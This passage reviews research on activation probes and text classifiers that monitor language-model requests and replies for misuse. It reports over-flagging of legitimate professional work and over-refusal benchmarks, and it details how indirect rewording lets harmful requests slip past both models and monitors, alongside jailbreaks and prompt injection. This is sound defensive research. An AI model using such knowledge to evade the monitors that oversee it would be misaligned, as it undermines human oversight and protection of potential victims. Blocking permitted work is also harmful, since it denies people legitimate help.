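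Both requests in a pair share a topic, so the words that distinguish them are presumably the ones that express the requested act, such as "classify" or "deploy". Relying on these words is somewhat justified, since users do express what they want in words. But a fraudster can also use a word like "classify", and the patterns in this dataset may not hold elsewhere. Language models drafted the pairs to one specification and one person selected them, so the legitimate requests may share phrases that real analysts don't use.

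Activations look better against text classifiers when neither the probes nor the classifiers were trained on matched pairs. Word-count and letter-sequence classifiers trained on the plain requests had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on those requests, but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, barely better than guessing. After the same kind of training, the probes scored between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. The activations therefore helped the probes transfer something from blunt commands to the subtler distinction, but not enough to set a usable threshold.

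A model can apparently tell which requests are harmful much better than a probe reading its activations. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 144 pairs, whereas the probe's AUROC on the same requests was 0.824. The model had the easier task, because it saw the two requests side by side. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked three models to judge one request at a time. The models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in each of four collections, including collections on which probes had failed. Those requests were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so the result is little evidence about borderline work.

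A probe might be able to use this ability if the operator first asks the model to classify the request. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a 29-token classification question after the user's request and reads the activations at the end of it. This consistently improved detection on datasets that the probe had not seen in training. Even a question with meaningless categories improved the ranking. For some models, naming the real categories, malicious and benign, also improved detection at low false-positive rates. The method needs no change to the model and adds little computation, but its benchmarks test for malicious inputs in general. A matched-pair test would show whether it also avoids flagging a malware analyst's legitimate work.

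### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Tsatsos found a milder version of the same problem on a larger set of prompts. He trained probes on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark for models that refuse too much. It includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but were judged safe by the benchmark's moderation process. Probes on four models flagged 29–42% of these prompts. They didn't flag prompts indiscriminately, since they flagged only 0–3% of ordinary instructions, and they caught 59–81% of the prompts that the benchmark labels toxic.

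Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold without checking it on other data. A stricter threshold might have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer toxic prompts. The room for improvement was limited because the probes' scores only partly separated toxic prompts from harmless but alarming ones, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a text-only classifier. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark's labels.

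Reusing a threshold chosen on one dataset led to too little blocking on another. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because those generally received lower scores.

False-positive rates on the same prompts also vary widely between studies. Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with at most 1.2% in Schwarz's main test. The studies differed in their training requests, how they read the activations and how they set the threshold, and any of these differences could explain the gap. A published false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to another probe's rate, even on the same benchmark.

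Replacing the model can also change the false-positive rate. Tsatsos applied his probes, without retraining them, to successor models that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. The AUROC on OR-Bench hardly fell for any of them, and for one it rose by 0.04. But the probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, up from 29–42%, an increase that someone monitoring only the AUROC would have missed.

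*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports the same pattern after harmless updates to a model: the false-positive rate at the old threshold moved while the AUROC changed little. It found that checking how well the probe ranked prompts missed most of the updates that damaged the probe, while measuring the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them. If a developer's customers include toxicologists, the trusted set should presumably include their requests, because an update could cause the probe to block them without affecting requests for recipes.

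### What probes learn from their training collections

These false alarms occur partly because a probe can respond to a request's source instead of its content. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewriting harmful requests to remove the harm but keep the grammar, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes, which were almost perfect on familiar requests, flagged 63–92% of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased those rewrites in different sentence patterns, the probes flagged at most 17%, so they had evidently learned the phrasing typical of the harmful collections.

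The rewriting was rather crude, which may exaggerate the effect. The instructions to GPT-4o asked for replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A model might well connect that phrase with money laundering, as a person would. Even so, most of the false alarms went away when the phrasing changed. Resemblance to the original words would not explain this unless the rephrasing also removed the resemblance.

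Phrasing can also cause a probe to miss harmful requests. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection, then tested it on harmful requests from two unfamiliar collections. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of these requests. One of the harmful training collections is called ForbiddenQuestions, and the harmless one consisted of instructions. A probe trained on these two could have learned to tell questions from commands, and would then have missed harmful requests written as commands.

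More varied training data helps but does not fully solve the problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 collections containing about 105,000 items, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email to hijack an AI agent. He left out one collection at a time, trained a probe on all the others and tested it on the missing one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on items from familiar collections and 0.912 on items from collections left out of training. Across four models, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

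Results for individual collections varied much more. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench without having trained on them, far more than Wang and colleagues' narrowly trained probes did, but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It flagged fewer than 1% of the instructions in one harmless collection, but 17% of the Enron emails, which are real office correspondence from the bankrupt energy company and not obviously harmful. It presumably flagged them because they resembled the emails that carried prompt injections.

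The make-up of such collections makes this kind of error more likely. Six of Fomin's collections contained only malicious items and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could infer an item's label from its source. The source was also easy to identify, as a classifier trained to name the collection from the activations was right 89% of the time.

Fomin then looked for features in a sparse autoencoder that were useful only because of a particular collection. He trained a classifier on the features and measured how much of each feature's weight survived when he left a collection out:

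retention = smallest value, over all collections, of (weight without that collection ÷ weight with all collections)

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the collections and 0.1 without one of them, its retention is 0.05, so most of its weight came from that collection. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 in Llama and 44% in Gemma-3-27B. The 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable cutoffs give 14% to 56% for Llama.

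Removing the 14 features Fomin had identified in Llama barely changed the AUROC because other features served the same function, so he doesn't claim that the 14 cause the loss. None of the seven standard remedies he tried gained more than 0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions that best identified the collections made detection slightly worse overall, which suggests that these directions overlap with those that indicate harm.

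Llama Guard, a classifier that reads the text, caught 97% of plainly harmful requests and flagged 3.0% of harmless items, while the probe caught 65% and flagged 3.7%. The probe did better on jailbreaks, catching 60% against Llama Guard's 29%. The better monitor therefore depends on which kind of misuse an operator expects. These figures don't measure how either monitor treats professionals.

A probe could avoid all of these shortcuts and still fail to apply a rule to a particular case. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied compliance with regulations, which may allow an action in one situation and forbid it in another. A bank's rules might let an employee send client records to a regulator but not to a broker. They found that activation scores reflected broad signs of risk, not how the rule related to the situation. Schwarz, who compares the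 result with his own, reports that safety classifiers that read text often failed in the same way. This matters because legitimate work on dangerous subjects is often acceptable only under such a rule, for example an agreement that lets a tester attack one company's network and no other.

### How close these tests come to real work

Schwarz's pairs are synthetic single requests in English, chosen to be difficult, so an operator can't use them to estimate what share of real traffic a probe would flag. A pharmacist's real conversation might begin with a page of context and continue for ten turns, which could make the purpose much clearer or add more alarming material. The models had at most 32 billion parameters. The larger ones had higher AUROCs on the matched pairs, but five models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish a trend.

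He was also the only human labeller. As a check, he had another language model label each request separately, and its labels matched his 94% of the time. Removing the pairs with disputed labels hardly changed the results. The same model rated the two requests in a pair as being on the same topic 93% of the time, but as having the same form only 72% of the time. Some of the difference that probes and word counts detected may therefore be in the form of the request rather than in the act.

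His labels also differ slightly from the distinction between exercising a capability and discussing it. Under his rules, a request isn't harmful just because it asks for a translation of harmful material, which makes sense for a moderator who needs to read a scam in a foreign language. But translating a complete phishing email exercises the capability, so a monitor based on his labels could let the translated email through.

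Alfano and colleagues' cyber monitor comes closer to professional use, since it covers whole conversations and tool use. But they leave chunks with conflicting verdicts out of the evaluation too, so the reported false-positive rate doesn't cover some of the most ambiguous security work, where professionals would need reassurance. They also leave open whether the monitor would work on other deployed systems.

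In a side test on three models, Schwarz read activations from the model's reply instead of the request. He compared activations from up to the first 20 tokens with stored examples of harmful and harmless activations. This method caught 90–99% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 46–74% of the legitimate ones. It also flagged 63–70% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which the probes on requests had almost never flagged. The labels still described the requests, so flagging a refusal of a harmful request would have counted as a success.

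## Does wording mislead monitors, and can training data correct it?

Mild wording may make a dangerous request look legitimate, just as alarming wording can make legitimate work look dangerous. For example, a fraudster can ask for a phishing email in the tone of someone curious about phishing, but a model that writes the email has still exercised the capability. Current text and activation monitors both miss many requests like this. Better training data corrects much of the problem in text classifiers, but there is less evidence for probes, and it is less encouraging.

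### One request, three wordings

In September 2026, Sripad Karne tested the effect of wording in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne used a language model to rewrite 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks so that each had an indirect version that implies the aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version that softens nothing. Two models, including the rewriter, checked that all three versions asked for the same thing in the same detail.

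Two people then reviewed 100 of these sets. One judged that the request stayed the same across versions in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They usually picked the intended version as the least explicit (88% and 83% of the time), but they put all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. So the contrast between indirect and blunt wording is fairly reliable, but the contrast between direct and blunt wording means little.

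Karne sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma-4-31B, an open chat model from Google, and counted a request as answered if a judge model found usable harmful help in at least one reply. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt form, 71 in direct form and 340 in indirect form. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, answering 27 in blunt form and 482 in indirect form.

So although Karne's monitors read only the requests, these labels record what the model produced.

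Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded indirectly. Two automatic graders compared those answers with the original requests, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344. People who read 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them usable for the original purpose. Judging by the output, most of the indirect requests were not milder ones that the model was right to answer. The senders may not all mean harm, though. A student and a fraudster could send the same indirect words, so a monitor that flags them will sometimes stop the student.

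The results also provide little evidence about biological hazards, because the rewriting model refused 29 of the requests, most of them about biology, and Karne had to drop them.

### What the monitors miss

Karne tested four text classifiers and three activation monitors, setting each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The linear probe and Latent Guard read the instruction-end position, and the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token of the prompt. These are the results for the indirect requests:

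| Monitor | What it reads | AUROC | Caught, of 307 the model refused | Caught, of 340 the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | text | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| linear probe | activations | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| attention probe | activations | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
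| Latent Guard | activations | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The activation monitors caught more refused requests than any text classifier did, but they caught these about three times as often as answered ones. Catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds little protection. An operator who looked only at AUROC would have ranked the two probes above every text classifier except WildGuard.

The refused requests may have been worse than the answered ones, which would make them easier to catch. Karne checked this for the text classifiers and found that, as a group, they caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category of harm. The 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly are a better comparison, because the underlying request stays the same. When these requests were worded in the ways Gemma answered, the activation monitors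 missed between 259 and 270 of them, and the text classifiers missed between 153 and 321.

With a looser threshold, the activation monitors miss fewer of the 344, between 93 and 170, but they flag 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%. The choice of ordinary prompts also affects the results. When Karne set the thresholds on a different collection of user prompts, the linear probe caught refused requests 8 times as often as answered ones, and the attention probe 11 times as often.

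Flagging every request that either of two monitors flagged did not beat the best single classifier at the same false-positive rate. Most pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have by chance.

A linear probe had a ratio of 3.8 at the reply-start position, where earlier tests found the model's plan to refuse, and 3.2 at the instruction-end position, a difference within the margin of error. So the probes' bias toward refused requests probably doesn't come only from detecting that plan. Wording seems to affect both the model's judgment of harm and its decision to refuse.

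### Why softer wording lowers the score

Karne measured how far each request's activations extended along Gemma's harmfulness direction, in standard deviations of ordinary prompts. Only 1% of ordinary prompts scored above 2.1. Indirect requests averaged 3.1 when Gemma refused them and 1.2 when it answered them. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused only in their blunter forms, the score fell by an average of 3.8 from the blunt version to the softest version it answered. A request that scored 5.0 in blunt form would drop to 1.2, well below the 2.1 threshold.

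The reading along the refusal direction also fell by 5.7. This limits the value of Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal have separate signals. If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but not the harm signal, a monitor can use the harm signal to catch requests the model fails to refuse. But softer wording weakens both signals, so the monitor tends to fail on the same requests as the model.

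The pattern also appears in instructions to robots. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), more explicit harmful instructions received higher probe scores in all six models tested. A probe on Llama-2-7B flagged 6% of the least explicit instructions, 49% of the middle group and all of the most explicit ones. These rates are rough because each threshold was based on a few dozen harmless instructions. The average score from a classifier that only counted words also rose, from 0.68 to 0.94, so vocabulary alone could produce the trend.

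All of this is correlation, and Karne used steering to test whether explicitness itself changes a monitor's verdict. The test used Qwen3Guard, a text classifier that is itself a language model and so has activations of its own. For half the requests, Karne computed

*e* = average of (activations on the blunt version − activations on the indirect version)

and then altered the classifier's activations on indirect requests from the other half, leaving the text as it was:

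*h*′ = *h* + *α* *s* *ê*

Here *ê* is *e* scaled to length 1, and *s* is the average distance between a request's blunt and indirect activations. Setting *α* to 1 therefore moves the activations as far as changing the wording from indirect to blunt does on average. The test covered only requests that Gemma had answered.

| Direction added | Flagged at *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.2 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
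| explicitness, from harmful requests | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| the same, with the harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| explicitness, from harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the most convincing. Karne derived that direction from 450 ordinary prompts rewritten at the same three levels, so it can't contain a difference between harmful and harmless content. Adding it still made the classifier flag nearly everything. It also raised the classifier's internal harm reading at least as much as the direction from harmful requests did. This suggests that what researchers call a harm direction partly measures bluntness.

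Karne tested only one classifier and one kind of intervention, and did not steer any probe. The direction may also include more than explicitness. The indirect versions of the harmful requests were the longest, with a median of 46 tokens compared with 32 for the blunt ones, so length or general style may account for some of the effect. That would be no better for a monitor, since length has no more to do with the hazard than tone does.

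### Training a text classifier on every wording

The obvious remedy is to train a monitor on soft wordings too. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time so that the monitor flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. Karne also trained some versions on 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench.

| Training data | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest harmless prompts flagged | Caught on 24 other benchmarks | Caught with persuasive framing |
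|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original classifier) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| harmful requests as first written, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 14% | 46% | 12% |
| the same plus hard negatives | 4% | 0% | 10% | 33% | 0% |
| harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16% | 11% | 64% | 58% |
| harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1% | 9% | 55% | 36% |
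| the same plus hard negatives | 91% | 2% | 8% | 44% | 4% |

(The first column covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in indirect form. The last column is a subset of the 24 benchmarks.)

A classifier trained on harmful requests in all three wordings caught almost all harmful requests, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. It had seen indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it treated that wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data removed most of those false alarms and kept the detection rate at 89%, up from 24% for the original classifier.

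Hard negatives had the opposite effect. OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect and close to a harmful subject, much like requests written to persuade a model to help. With no harmful examples in that style, the classifier learned to treat the style as safe, and its detection rate fell from 42% to 4%. Even when the training data included harmful requests in all three wordings, the hard negatives erased the classifier's gains on persuasive requests and left it catching fewer than the original classifier (4% against 8%). Detection on Karne's own requests stayed at 91%, so a developer who added hard negatives to reduce complaints from security analysts could easily miss the damage by testing only on those requests.

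The remaining problem is false alarms on harmless prompts that contain violent or criminal words. Karne reduced these from 9% to 5% by adding harmless requests with such words to the training data, again in three wordings, and by penalizing changes from the original classifier's scores on harmless examples. Detection of Karne's own requests hardly changed, but detection of persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%.

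Those additions worked only when the training data also included ordinary text. In another version, every harmless training example contained an alarming word. That classifier flagged almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts, but it gave 7–11% of ordinary prompts a score close to the maximum. With a threshold strict enough to bring its false-positive rate back to 1%, it caught only 40% of the harmful indirect requests.

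The same training had a similar effect on Llama Guard 3. When the training data presented both classes in three wordings, the model's detection rate on harmful indirect requests rose from 5% to 90%, but it then flagged 30% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

### Would the same training work for a probe?

Karne did not retrain any activation monitor, and doing so may help less than retraining Qwen3Guard did. Retraining Qwen3Guard changed its activations, and the gap in its internal harm reading between the indirect requests that Gemma refused and those Gemma answered shrank from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations. Retraining a probe changes only how it weights the monitored model's activations, not the activations themselves.

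Suppose a request's activations consist of two numbers. If harmful intent adds (2, 1) to them and blunt wording adds (2, 0), a probe with weights (0, 1) responds to the intent and ignores the wording. If both add (2, 0), no weights can separate them. Better training data would solve the problem only in the first case. Karne's experiments don't show which case Gemma is closer to.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda provide some evidence about probes, though they used hard negatives to test them, not to correct them. They trained one probe on blunt harmful commands and everyday instructions in English, and another on XSTest's unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. Both probes separated the two classes almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.997 for the XSTest probe. The XSTest probe worked best at layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B and the other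 at layer 13, which fits the idea that the finer distinction takes more computation.

They then translated the prompts into nine languages and applied the English probes without retraining. The probe trained on easy examples kept an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language. The XSTest probe stayed above 0.96 in French, Spanish and Mandarin but fell to about 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic, barely better than guessing. Results on a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, were similar. So a probe that can distinguish harmful requests from their look-alikes in one language may fail to do so in another, even when an easier test shows no problem.

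Bad translation may explain some of the loss, particularly in Amharic. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same on this check, yet AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. But the check measures shared letter sequences, so it might not detect the loss of a double meaning, which many harmless XSTest prompts depend on.

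*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) comes closer to testing the remedy on probes. Its labels mark whether an AI agent has read a hidden command, not what the agent does next. The training data paired each attack in a recognisable format with an attack-free version that had the same tool output at the same point in the conversation. It also included harmless requests in the attackers' format and attacks in plain text, so formatting alone couldn't predict the label.

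The false-alarm rate on the clean twins fell from 80% to 17%. But in applications absent from training, the probe caught 58% of plain-text attacks, down from 95%, even though the training data included plain-text attacks. As with OR-Bench, matched negatives reduced the false alarms they targeted but weakened detection elsewhere.

More hard negatives of the same kind may not help. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) added 419 hard negatives to the training data of two text classifiers for prompt injection. False alarms disappeared on similar, template-like prompts but persisted on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources, which are closer to real security work. The same happened with 100, 200 or 300 examples. The benchmark did not test hard negatives chosen to match the outside sources, which might have worked better.

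Resetting the threshold is easier than collecting new examples, but it corrects only part of the error. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) shows this on a harmless task, deciding whether a text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. When the negative examples contained only background text, a probe on a Qwen model ranked the texts in each scenario perfectly but averaged 64% accuracy across the two classes at its original threshold. Resetting the threshold raised accuracy to 90%, and also adding irrelevant sentences to the negative examples, so that extra text was no longer a clue, raised it to 97%.

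### Contrasts that teach the act

A probe can learn to rely on a style of wording if that style appears under only one label in its training data. Suppose the training set contains a blunt request for a usable phishing email and a mild request for an explanation of phishing. A probe can label both correctly from tone alone. If the set also includes a mild request for the email and a blunt request for the explanation, a probe that relies only on tone gets half of the four wrong.

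Karne's training data varies tone within each class but doesn't keep the subject constant between classes, because the harmless requests come from ordinary traffic. A classifier trained on it could therefore learn to ignore tone but still rely on the subject, and so flag a toxicologist's harmless requests.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) provides the contrast missing there by keeping the subject fixed and changing the task. Models get three tasks for each of 430 flaws in real software: explain the flaw, produce a minimal input that triggers it, and write a working exploit. For one flaw in PHP, a language used to build websites, the explanation describes how poor error handling could let the program write outside its memory, while the triggering input only makes PHP crash under a testing tool. The benchmark tests models, not probes, and its requests would probably need more varied wording before they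 could be used to train a probe. Otherwise the probe could learn to treat the word "explain" as safe and "exploit" as unsafe. Schwarz's classifiers showed a similar problem on matched pairs, where word counts did almost as well as activations.

None of these studies trained a probe on requests that vary both the act and the tone within one subject. Alfano and colleagues' system for generating attacks could produce such data for cybersecurity, because it can change the user's persona, the length of the conversation or the model being attacked without changing the user's objective.

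A developer could check the result by comparing how far a probe's score moves when the label changes with how far it moves when only the wording changes. *CG-Probes* (2026) did this for probes that grade patients' questions to a medical service. For two of the three properties graded, changing the grade while keeping the topic moved the score 3.7 and 6.2 times as far as a paraphrase did. Those probes read a text encoder's embeddings rather than a chat model's activations, but the same check would work for either.

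Even a training set with every combination of act and tone would teach a probe only what the user wants. To teach it what the model does, the set must pair the same request with different replies. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) labels its examples by what the assistant's reply does, never by the topic or how alarming the request sounds. In one group, the user asks for something that would enable serious harm, and the assistant either declines briefly or supplies the procedure.

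*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar contrast as a test on agents. It copies a harmful conversation up to the point where the assistant is about to act, then replaces the action with a refusal, so the two versions get identical scores until they diverge. Gemma wrote all the refusals, so a probe trained on these pairs might learn to recognise Gemma's way of refusing. Both contrasts compare compliance with refusal, so a probe trained only on them would have no examples of long, frank explanations that stop short of a usable procedure, the kind of reply a toxicologist or security trainer most often needs.

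## Does it help to read activations while the model writes its answer?

A monitor that reads only the request has to predict how the model will respond. Once the model starts writing, each new token becomes input, so the activations also depend on the reply so far. A monitor that reads them then can use information from the reply itself, whether that is a usable phishing email or a refusal. For hazards that consist of text, no other kind of monitoring comes closer to catching a model as it exercises a capability.

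Probes that read activations while the model writes its reply have done well at detecting hazardous answers without flagging ordinary conversations. There is much less evidence that they also avoid flagging lectures, critiques or refusals on the same hazardous subjects.

### One label for hundreds of tokens

Training such a probe is awkward because researchers usually have only one label for a whole exchange (a request and its reply). Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of background on phishing and then a 100-token email that is ready to send. The exchange is labeled harmful, but its first 200 tokens could also have opened a lecture. If half of the training exchanges with that opening end in an email and half in a lecture, a probe that has to predict the label at every token can do no better than give a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening, even when a lecture follows. Waiting until the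 reply is finished would avoid this, but the user would already have the email.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic built to handle this problem. Its purpose is to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token *t* it computes the usual linear score, *z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*, from the activations of all the layers at once. It then averages the latest 16 scores,

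*m*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

and converts the average into a probability of harm, *p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*ₜ)), so that an average of 0 means 50%.

This example uses a made-up reply of ten tokens, a window of four tokens instead of 16, and a threshold of 0. The third token mentions something hazardous in passing, and usable instructions begin at the seventh.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
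|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of the last four | – | – | – | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The mention has the highest single score in the reply, but the average stays below the threshold until the ninth token, when three tokens in a row from the instructions have scored high.

The second change is to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

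loss = Σₜ *a*ₜ × penalty at token *t*

*a*ₜ = exp(*m*ₜ / *τ*) / Σₛ exp(*m*ₛ / *τ*)

The penalty is −log *p*ₜ if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) if it is harmless, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The weights *a*ₜ add up to 1 and are largest for the tokens where the probe gives the highest probability of harm. The constant *τ* sets how strongly the weights favour those tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues used *τ* = 1. In the example, the last two averages get about 82% of the weight. Training therefore concentrates on the suspicious end of the reply, and giving the innocent opening a low score adds little to the penalty. In a harmless exchange, the weights favour whichever passage looks most harmful. This suits a monitor that cuts off the reply at its first flag, because a single false alarm would interrupt a legitimate answer.

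Each change improved the probe, and the two together worked best. Windows much longer than 16 tokens made it worse.

Averaging over a window of tokens filters out brief mentions, but a toxicology lecture can stay on its subject for a thousand tokens, and the hazardous part of a reply may be one line of code. Averaging therefore separates short passages from sustained ones, which only partly matches the difference between discussing a capability and exercising it.

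### Results on replies and on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which outside testers had tried to extract weapons-related information. The researchers judged harm by the model's reply, which a language model graded against a list of details found in an unprotected model's answer. Further filters removed refusals. In the harmful examples, therefore, the model had exercised the capability, which is rare in work on probes. The harmless examples were ordinary conversations. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

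The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It beat a small text classifier and nearly matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also takes far less computation. A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores also agreed less with the text classifiers' scores than those agreed with each other. This is decent evidence that the activations contribute something that a good reader of the text misses, though it doesn't show what that something is. (Cunningham and colleagues tuned the mix on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.)

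In the full system, the probe monitors every exchange as Claude writes. If its score passes a low threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with a published 0.38% for the previous system.

Most of that improvement can't be credited to the probe. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the predecessor, it flagged only 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system made of text classifiers alone flagged 0.036%. The system with the probe flagged slightly more than the two-stage system, but it clearly used less compute, 3.5% of the predecessor's compared with 28%. It may also be more secure. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, compared with five in 569,000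 for the two-stage system. But at the two-stage system's rate, they would be expected to find about 1.7 in 198,000 queries, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 0.05% figure is the share of traffic that the whole system flagged, not the probe's own false-positive rate. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or 110 exchanges for every one that the system flagged. This is not a design fault, because a first stage is supposed to be over-sensitive. A greater worry for scientists is that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did when thresholds were matched on ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report this without giving a rate.

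A low flag rate across all traffic can also hide a high rate among specialists. A rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million exchanges. If toxicology students accounted for 1,000 of those exchanges and 400 of the flags, the system would have stopped 40% of their exchanges. Nothing suggests that the real figure is anywhere near that high, but the overall rate can't rule it out.

### Harmless security work

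In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did measure errors on specialist cybersecurity requests. They tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed. These probes read prompts, including whole conversations, but not replies as the model writes them. The study is still relevant here because its probes also have to combine scores from many tokens, and because the test included harmless requests that resemble attacks.

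In most of the designs, a small network first turns each token's activations into a shorter list *y*ⱼ, and a learned list *v* converts that into a score, *v* · *y*ⱼ. There are several ways to combine the scores of *n* tokens:

mean: (1/*n*) Σⱼ *v* · *y*ⱼ

attention: Σⱼ *c*ⱼ (*v* · *y*ⱼ), with learned weights *c*ⱼ

maximum: the largest *v* · *y*ⱼ

(The real probes do this with several lists *v* at once and add up the results.)

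Suppose that a harmful passage takes up 10 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, and that those tokens score 5 while the rest score −1. The maximum is 5, but the mean is −0.94, almost the same as it would be without the passage. This dilution is a serious problem with prompts of up to a million tokens. A linear probe that took the mean missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts, and an attention probe missed 88%. But taking the maximum makes the probe depend on single tokens again, and one probe of that kind flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

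| | Linear probe, mean | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless items flagged** | | | |
| ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| security requests that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| security conversations that never turn malicious | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Harmful items missed** | | | |
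| short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| requests rewritten to evade detection | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of look-alike security requests, about ten times its rate for ordinary coding requests. The look-alikes are discussion or legitimate work: questions about how a famous data breach happened, requests to review code for weaknesses, and exercises from security courses. The 6.7% rate is still half that of Gemini 2.5 Flash and far below what Schwarz found for his simple probes on matched pairs. Kramár and colleagues had trained their probes on expert-labelled look-alikes, which may explain much of the difference from Schwarz's result, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

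The 11.5% for whole conversations is a rough figure. Every rate for that test set is a multiple of 1/61, so the set probably contained 61 conversations, of which the selected probe flagged seven.

These false alarms result partly from a policy choice. Kramár and colleagues compared probes using an error measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as one on a look-alike, and they chose the threshold without using look-alikes. They consider it acceptable to flag a look-alike occasionally. A company whose customers are mostly security analysts would presumably choose differently.

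Like Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using two stages. Sending the 8% of prompts that the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

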